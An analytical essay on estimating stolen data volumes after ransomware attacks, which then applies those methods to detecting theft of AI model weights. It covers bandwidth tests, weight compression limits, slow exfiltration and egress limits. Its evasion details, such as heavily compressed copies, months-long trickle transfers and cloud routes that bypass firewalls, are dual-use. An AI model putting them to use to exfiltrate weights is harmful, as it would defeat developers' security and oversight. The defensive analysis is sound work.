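Police sometimes recover a copy of stolen data that the attackers never published in full. In the best-known example, the Conti group attacked Ireland's national health service in May 2021 and claimed to have taken 700 GB. That December, Irish police gave the health service a copy of stolen data they had received through US authorities.

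The copy allowed the health service to work out whose information the attackers had, but this took most of a year. In late 2022 it planned to contact about 113,000 people, 24% more than the final number of about 91,000, even though staff already had the files. The health service does not appear to have published the size of the copy, so outsiders cannot compare it with Conti's figure of 700 GB. It is also not certain that the police recovered everything Conti took.

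The estimate for a much smaller theft was consistent with the number of files later published. Conti attacked the Scottish Environment Protection Agency on Christmas Eve 2020. In mid-January the agency estimated that the attackers had taken about 1.2 GB and at least 4,000 files, and about a week later Conti published slightly more than 4,000. The agency did not explain how it had reached its estimate. If it relied on samples or a list of files from the attackers, the match shows that Conti described the theft accurately, but not that investigators could measure it independently.

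Other published sets show what thieves took from a particular place, but they have no earlier estimate to compare with, so they can't be used to check whether an investigator working from traces would have got the amount right. In June 2023 the Play group released about 1.3 million files from Xplain, a software company that works for the Swiss government. Switzerland's cyber-security centre reported in March 2024 that about 65,000 of the files, or 5%, concerned the federal administration, and that about 5,000 of those contained sensitive information. In August 2025 the Interlock group published 43 GB from the city of St Paul, Minnesota, which the city traced mostly to a shared drive in its parks department.

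### People per gigabyte

The official figures show that the volume of data stolen in an attack is a poor predictor of how many people it affected.

| Case | Volume | People | People per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medibank, 2022 | 520 GB, alleged | 9.7 million | about 18,700 |
| Capita, 2023 | 975 GB | 6,656,037 | about 6,800 |
| Advanced, 2022 | 19 GB | 82,946 | about 4,400 |
| Australian Clinical Labs, 2022 | 86 GB | 223,000 | about 2,600 |
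| Columbus, 2024 | 3.1 TB, published part | 500,000 | about 160 |
| Dallas, 2023 | 1.169 TB | 30,253 | about 26 |

Dallas and Capita lost similar amounts of data, but the Capita theft affected about 220 times as many people. The Dallas figure comes from the city's own report on an attack by the Royal group, which spent about four weeks in the city's network before encrypting anything. Using Capita's ratio of people affected to data stolen, an estimate for Dallas would be about 8 million people, roughly six times the city's population, while using the Dallas ratio for Capita would give about 25,000.

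The main reason is that different kinds of files contain data on very different numbers of people. If a row in a pension database takes 500 bytes to store a person's name, address, date of birth and bank account, one gigabyte covers 2 million people. A gigabyte of passport scans at 1 MB each covers 1,000 people, and a gigabyte of maps or training videos may cover none. Stealing 500 GB of video and 1 GB of database records would therefore affect about as many people as stealing the database records alone.

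The figures also count people in different ways. Medibank's 9.7 million is the number of current and former customers whose information it held, all of whom the regulator considers exposed. Advanced, which supplies software to Britain's health service, counted the people in the stolen files. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) on that case gives the total as 82,946, or 79,404 without those who had died. Advanced thought the count probably still included duplicates that it couldn't reliably remove. Such differences might change a ratio by a few per cent, or even double it, but they can't explain why one ratio is hundreds of times another.

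Volume is also a poor guide to harm. The 19 GB stolen from Advanced was the smallest theft in the table, but it included instructions for getting into the homes of 890 people. The ICO does not assume that all 975 GB stolen from Capita was personal data.

An investigator who knows which folders the attackers took can search a backup of them for names, account numbers and other identifiers, then remove duplicates to count the people affected. If the folders are unknown, the best available figure may be the number of people whose data the attackers could reach, which can be far too high. Either method is better than multiplying the number of gigabytes stolen by a ratio from another theft.

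### Which thefts never get a reference set

The thefts that can be checked are not typical, because attackers publish data mainly to punish victims who refuse to pay. In the Dutch cases described earlier where researchers believed data had been stolen, 37.5% of victims paid, and most of the data taken from them will never be published. Public bodies such as the British Library, Columbus and the Los Angeles schools are common among the cases that can be checked, partly because many of them refuse to pay and partly because they publish reports that a private company would keep confidential.

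Published sets reveal underestimates much more readily than overestimates. Suppose 20 companies each lose 100 GB. Investigators estimate 70 GB at ten of them and 130 GB at the other ten. In each group, the attackers publish all 100 GB from five companies and only 50 GB from the other five.

| Estimate | 100 GB published | 50 GB published |
|---|---|---|
| 70 GB | Five estimates visibly too low | Five estimates look possible |
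| 130 GB | Five estimates look possible | Five estimates look possible |

All 20 estimates are off by 30 GB, but an outsider can prove only five of them wrong, all of which are too low. The publication of 100 GB does not disprove an estimate of 130 GB, because the attackers might be keeping the rest. The public record will therefore make investigators seem to underestimate thefts more often than they do.

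Findings that nothing was stolen are even harder to check, because later publication can disprove them, as it did at Australian Clinical Labs, but nothing can confirm them. Many similar findings may have been correct and attracted no attention. Others may have been wrong but went undetected because the attackers sold the data privately or deleted it after a payment.

Recovered copies could correct some of this bias, because a seized server may hold data from victims who paid, as LockBit's did. If those victims kept their original estimates, investigators could compare them with the recovered data without publishing anyone's files. The server may still be missing some stolen data, but attackers are less likely to have chosen its contents for their effect on the public.

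### The errors side by side

The table compares each early figure with the best later one. A negative number means that the early figure was too low.

| Case | Early figure or statement | Later evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured or estimated volume** | | | |
| British Library | 440 GB leaving the network | Some 600 GB of files | −27%, before allowing for compression |
| Scottish Environment Protection Agency | At least 4,000 files, about 1.2 GB | Slightly more than 4,000 files published | Close, but perhaps not independent |
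| Capita | About 975 GB | No published set | Untested |
| Dallas | 1.169 TB | No published set known | Untested |
| Advanced | About 19 GB | No published set known | Untested |
| **Attackers' claims** | | | |
| Medibank | 200 GB | 520 GB alleged by the regulator | −62%, if the allegation is right |
| Columbus | 6.5 TB | 3.1 TB published | At most +110% |
| Los Angeles schools | 500 GB | About 500 GB, in press reports | Close, but perhaps the same figure |
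| Irish health service | 700 GB | Recovered copy of undisclosed size | Unknown |
| **People** | | | |
| Capita, January 2024 | 4,037,496 | 6,656,037 | −39% |
| Irish health service | About 113,000 | About 91,000 | +24% |
| **Statements about the theft** | | | |
| Australian Clinical Labs | No evidence of theft | 86 GB published | Missed the whole theft |
| Columbus | Data unusable | Readable files | Wrong |
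| Los Angeles schools | No evidence of psychological evaluations | About 2,000 student assessment records | Wrong |

The British Library is the only case with both a byte count measured before publication and a published data set of known size. The published set was 1.36 times the network total (600/440), but that ratio is not a valid correction factor for other network totals. If the difference came from compression, the right factor depends on what the files were and whether the attackers compressed them. If it came from a second transfer, the factor depends on what the provider missed.

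There are also too few cases to show much about how often estimates are accurate. A generous count would treat both the British Library and Scottish agency estimates as successes, meaning within 30% of the published amount. Even if these two cases were a random sample, the true success rate could be as low as 22% at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/2)). Ten successes out of ten would raise that minimum to 74%. The two cases are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

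The British Library case shows that a count kept outside the victim's network can give the right scale of a theft even after the attackers have deleted logs and destroyed servers. At Australian Clinical Labs, a professional investigation that had few records to examine missed 86 GB of stolen data.

The evidence is somewhat better on counts of people, because Capita and the Irish health service both substantially revised their counts long after the attacks. An early count should therefore come with an explanation of which data the reviewers have not yet examined and whether they have removed duplicates. The evidence does not show that attackers consistently overstate or understate how much they stole. Medibank's attackers may have understated it, and the evidence from Columbus and Ireland is too incomplete to show whether the attackers' claims were exaggerated.

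Victims could improve this record with little effort if their investigators wrote down a range, with its units and method, before any data appeared. A regulator could later publish that range beside the size of the leaked or recovered set. The ICO, for example, already has byte counts from Capita and Advanced. Twenty or thirty such pairs would give a first idea of how often the true amount falls inside the range.

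## Applying these methods to the theft of AI model weights

Suppose intruders spend three weeks with administrator rights on the servers that hold an AI developer's newest model, then delete the logs. The developer has to find out whether the intruders took a complete copy of the weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

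Ransomware cases are the closest large body of experience with measuring a theft after the attackers have wiped the logs. There appears to be no public account of an investigation that confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights over a network. In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six Chinese companies were copying American models on a large scale through distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) names Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the targets. Distillation doesn't require the weight files, so a search for large unexplained transfers would not find it.

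### How big a model is

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, called parameters. The size of the files is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. One trillion parameters at one byte each come to 1 TB, close to the 975 GB stolen from Capita.

Developers commonly use a format called BF16, which takes two bytes per parameter, and often run the finished model in a smaller format to save memory. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) cites a 2024 RAND report on weight security, in which Nevo and colleagues noted that companies commonly serve models at half or even a quarter of their original size.

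| Bits per parameter | One trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 5.6 TB |
| 8 | 1 TB | 2.8 TB |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 1.4 TB |

The last column fits Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models that anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its weights in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has the same number of parameters, and its published files total 1.56 TB according to the programmer Willison (2026), or about 4.5 bits per parameter. The average is above 4 bits because most of K3 is in a 4-bit format that needs some extra bits for scaling, and other parts take 16 bits per parameter. The files of K3.1 Pro should be about as large if Moonshot stored them the same way.

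### Testing for a complete copy

Parts of this measurement are easier than in a ransomware case because the developer already knows which files matter and whose they are, and can keep an exact list of them. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, for example, comes as 64 numbered weight files, many of them 9.81 GB. Hugging Face, where Moonshot publishes its models, displays the exact size and hash of each weight file, as it does for yujiepan's *kimi-linear / model.safetensors*. A developer can record the same details for a model it keeps private.

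An investigator can search the flow records for transfers that match the sizes of the weight files. A 9.81 GB file produces about 10.2 GB of traffic with packet headers, so a series of connections of almost exactly that size would be a strong sign that someone had copied the files one by one. Not finding such a series does little to rule out theft, because the thief could have bundled the files together or split them up. If a suspicious file turns up later, a matching hash proves it is an exact copy, but converting the weights to another format changes the hash.

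The most useful thing the developer knows is the total size of the weights. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole, unlike payroll data, where even three stolen sheets can do harm. The investigator can therefore ask whether enough data left the network to make up a complete copy, which is easier to answer than exactly how much left.

Let *M* be the size of the copy, *T* the outbound traffic that nobody can explain, after removing headers, and *e* the margin of error in measuring it. The thief can't have sent a complete copy by that route if

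*T*(1 + *e*) < *M*.

Suppose the developer's model has one trillion parameters in 2 TB of BF16 files. The servers can reach the internet only through one firewall, which forwards its records to a system the intruders never entered, and the records have no gaps. The records show 620 GB of unexplained outbound traffic over the three weeks, or about 600 GB without headers. The investigator allows a margin of 5%, mainly for uncertainty about headers, since even sampled flow records would be accurate to within 1% for a transfer this large. The upper limit is 630 GB, less than a third of 2 TB, so no complete copy of the original files left through that firewall.

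The test can rule out a theft but can't prove one. If the unexplained traffic had come to 2.1 TB, it could have been a full copy, half a copy sent twice, or something else entirely.

The investigator also has to add up the unexplained traffic on all routes before applying the test. If two firewalls each carried 1.1 TB of it, neither alone could account for a 2 TB copy, but the thief could have sent half the files through each.

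Gaps in the records matter more here than in most ransomware cases because data centres have fast connections. At 10 gigabits per second, 2 TB takes 27 minutes to send, so half an hour of missing records is enough to make the test useless.

### How far the weights can shrink

A thief can compress the files before sending them, and how much smaller they can get depends mostly on whether the thief wants an exact copy.

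#### Exact copies

BF16 stores a number much as scientific notation does, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and seven for the digits. The sign and digits are close to random, so they hardly compress. The exponents compress much better. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponent values were in use, and that some of those were far more common than others. A good code can therefore store an exponent in about 2.6 bits on average instead of 8.

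That leaves about 10.6 of the 16 bits, or 66% of the original size, which is the limit *ZipServ* (2026) calculates. The method in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* reduces the files to about 70%. *NeuralZip* (2026) measured slightly less compressible exponents in some models, at 2.7 to 3.3 bits, which would leave 67 to 71% of the original size. Going beyond the exponents would save little more. *LCT* (2026) puts the further saving at 0.08 bits per parameter for numbers that follow a bell curve.

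These results are similar across models, so an investigator can be fairly confident that an exact copy of 2 TB of BF16 files needs at least 1.3 TB. The 630 GB limit still rules out such a copy. Files already in a 4-bit format probably shrink much less because they contain little redundancy.

The figure is lower for a thief who already has an earlier version of the model and needs only the differences. Developers often build a new model by training an old one further, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) compressed the differences between successive saved versions of a model to as little as 38% of their original size. For a 2 TB model that would be 760 GB, only 130 GB above the 630 GB limit. The paper compared versions saved during a single training run, and two released models could differ more.

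#### Approximate copies

Rounding the numbers saves far more space but somewhat reduces the model's quality. Brown and colleagues tested this on the assumption that a thief would accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training, which a company serving customers would not normally want to do.

One paper reports reducing Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, to 1.15 bits per parameter and retraining it on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

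The results for a model with 7 billion parameters were much worse. At about 1.5 bits, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on an exam where guessing scores about 25%. At about 3 bits, it scored 65.5%. But this model got only a twentieth as much retraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether it was harder to compress or just needed more retraining.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction. They based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not test whether the compressed model still worked. The estimate is a reason for caution, but the evidence is too weak to treat it as the size of a usable copy.

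The best evidence on a very large model comes from *Kimi K3 GGUF*, in which the Hugging Face user qtum compares several compressed versions of Kimi K3, all made without retraining. The smallest usable ones take up 540 to 594 GB, which is 35 to 38% of the size of the published files, or 1.5 to 1.7 bits per parameter. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (1 is perfect), rose from 1.35 to between 1.88 and 1.96. The test used only 12 short passages, but the increase was well outside the margin of error. An attempt to store most of the weights at about 1.1 bits each produced a model that didn't work at all.

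One of qtum's versions also left out 7% of K3's "experts" (the sub-networks the model switches between) with no measurable further loss. So a thief may not need every part of a model, and the test should allow for that too.

Applied to the one-trillion-parameter model, these ratios give very different answers:

| Form of the copy | Bits per parameter | Size | Does a limit of 630 GB rule it out? |
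|---|---|---|---|
| Original BF16 files | 16 | 2,000 GB | Yes |
| Exact copy, compressed | about 10.6 | about 1,325 GB | Yes |
| 8-bit version | 8 | 1,000 GB | Yes |
| Differences from an earlier version | about 6.1 | 760 GB | Yes, narrowly |
| 4-bit version | 4 | 500 GB | No |
| As small as qtum's smallest usable K3 | about 1.5 | 193 GB | No |
| As small as the retrained Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 144 GB | No |

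The 4-bit row is the most worrying, because a developer may have a version of that size ready to serve customers, and it would work nearly as well as the original. An investigator could rule out even the smallest copy in the table only if the firewall recorded less than 137 GB of unexplained data (144 ÷ 1.05).

The investigator can convert the limit into bits per parameter instead of giving a misleading yes or no. Here, 630 GB is about 5 bits for each of the trillion parameters. The report could state, "Complete firewall records show that no copy of the whole model at more than about 5 bits per parameter left by this route." An engineer can then judge how well a copy compressed below that size would work.

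Making a smaller copy also takes time and computing power, and the process may leave traces. Converting Kimi K3 took qtum about 2 hours 40 minutes on 96 processor threads, after 11 hours of preparation on a machine with 2 TB of memory. An investigator can look for a job that read the entire model and wrote a much smaller set of files. There will be no such job if the thief took a reduced version that the developer had already made.

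### Where the comparison with ransomware breaks down

The first difficulty is that developers mostly keep weights on Linux servers and in cloud storage, where there is no SRUM database. A copy sent from the developer's cloud account to another account with the same provider may also bypass every firewall the developer controls, and customers sometimes have to switch on the storage logs that record who read each file.

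The weights may also be on other companies' machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post about Claude's developer, argues that the company is unlikely to withstand corporate spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which host its weights. Anthropic staff have disputed this. Either way, anyone investigating a theft from a host's data centre would depend on the host for the records.

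Normal traffic can hide a theft more easily at an AI developer than at an engineering firm or a library. A service that sends out 10 gigabits per second on average sends 108 TB a day. A thief who takes 1 TB in a day adds less than 1%, which would be too little to distinguish from ordinary daily variation. Totals for each destination help, as they do in ransomware cases, but the developer may itself send complete copies of the model to new data centres, and those transfers would be the same size as a theft. Brown and colleagues also consider a thief who hides the weights in replies to ordinary-looking customer accounts. None of that traffic would count as unexplained, so the test could wrongly rule out that route.

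Ransomware groups usually finish within days, but a state intelligence service can take months. Sending 1 TB in one day requires an average of 93 megabits per second (10¹² × 8 ÷ 86,400), but sending it over 90 days requires only about 1 megabit per second, less than a typical video stream. At that rate, a firewall that keeps seven days of logs would hold records of only 78 GB of the terabyte.

Keeping logs for longer solves only part of the problem, because harmless traffic that nobody can explain also accumulates. At 20 GB a day, it reaches 1.8 TB after 90 days, so even with complete records an investigator could not rule out a 1 TB copy. Over five days it reaches only 100 GB, which would hardly affect the investigation.

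Much of the evidence available in ransomware cases will also be missing when a state steals a model. The state wants the developer never to find out, so it won't send a ransom note, sample files or a file list. It also has nothing to gain by publishing the weights, so the absence of a leak doesn't show that they weren't stolen, and nobody may ever be able to check the investigator's estimate.

Marking the weights could help if a stolen copy surfaces. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit code in one layer of a model by making tiny changes to its numbers. The code can record when and where the developer made that copy, for example which data centre held it. The code took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training, which would normally change the file's hash. They did not test it against deliberate removal. To read the code, the developer needs to examine the stolen weights,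 which it can't do if the thief keeps them on a private server.

### Limiting what can leave

A developer can make a theft of model weights slower and easier to measure by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put preliminary limits of this kind in place, as part of a set of more than 100 security controls. The company hopes to lower the limits until a thief who had broken into much of its network would still struggle to finish copying a model before someone noticed. Anthropic's accompanying report describes the controls as protection against non-state attackers, so they are not evidence that the company could stop a government.

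The idea had been around for at least a year. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) cites the RAND report and another 2024 proposal, by Greenblatt, and explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

A limit on outgoing data has to allow for the data customers receive. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives about ten pages a day, or 30,000 bytes. The 100 million daily users in their example would together receive 3 TB a day, more than a full BF16 copy of a one-trillion-parameter model. Half an hour of speech takes 960 times as much data as the ten pages. A single limit for the whole service would therefore be too high to stop a theft.

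*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the replies, which would allow a tighter limit on outgoing data because text compresses much further than weights do. It also suggests having the most capable models send only short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text for the customer. Brown and colleagues recommend keeping the servers that hold the weights physically separate from those that send out images and speech, so that the limit on the servers with the weights can stay low. Both arrangements would take considerable engineering, and too strict a limit would delay replies to paying customers.

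The chance of catching a slow theft depends on how long it takes. If the developer has a probability *p* of noticing the thief on any given day, the thief remains undetected for *t* days with probability (1 − *p*)^*t*, according to a simple model in Brown and colleagues' paper. Suppose a limit leaves the thief 5 megabits per second to use, and *p* is 2%:

| Copy of the one-trillion-parameter model | Time to send | Chance of finishing undetected |
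|---|---|---|
| Original BF16 files, 2 TB | 37 days | 47% |
| Smallest copy in the earlier table, 144 GB | 2.7 days | 95% |

The limit gives the developer a better than even chance of catching someone who sends the original files, but almost no chance of catching someone who compresses them heavily. A developer that sets its limit by the size of the original files will have much less protection than it expects. The model also assumes, probably wrongly, that the daily chance of detection does not depend on how much data the thief sends.

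A limit on outbound bandwidth also helps investigators, provided the intruders could not tamper with the equipment that enforces it. It caps the amount that could have been stolen even when every log is gone, much as the speed of an office connection does in a ransomware case. At 5 megabits per second, no more than 1.13 TB could have left in three weeks, which rules out theft of the 2 TB original but not of an 8-bit copy.

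### Whether reconstruction is worth the effort

Some would argue that developers should spend their money on limits and access controls and give little thought to reconstructing thefts. A bank can cancel a stolen card number and a hospital can warn its patients, but a developer that learns its model was stolen months ago cannot get it back. Reconstruction also works least well against the most dangerous thief, a state that spreads the copying over months and hides it in normal traffic.

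A tight limit on outbound data probably protects model weights better than any amount of forensic skill, because it works before the loss and doesn't depend on knowing which traffic is suspicious. But limits can fail, and an attacker with enough access may be able to change them. The developer and its government would then need to know whether a rival probably has the model, since that affects how they prepare for its misuse and how urgently they need to find out how the attacker got in. Without records, they would have to guess after every serious intrusion.

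The two aims also compete less than one would conclude from the argument, because equipment that limits traffic has to count it anyway. Hourly totals for 10,000 pairs of source and destination, at 100 bytes per entry, take up less than 9 GB a year, provided the developer groups its customers instead of listing each one. The developer should store these totals where an administrator of the model servers can't delete them, along with a log of every program and account that reads the weight files and a list of the sizes and hashes of every version of the model it has made, including the small ones.
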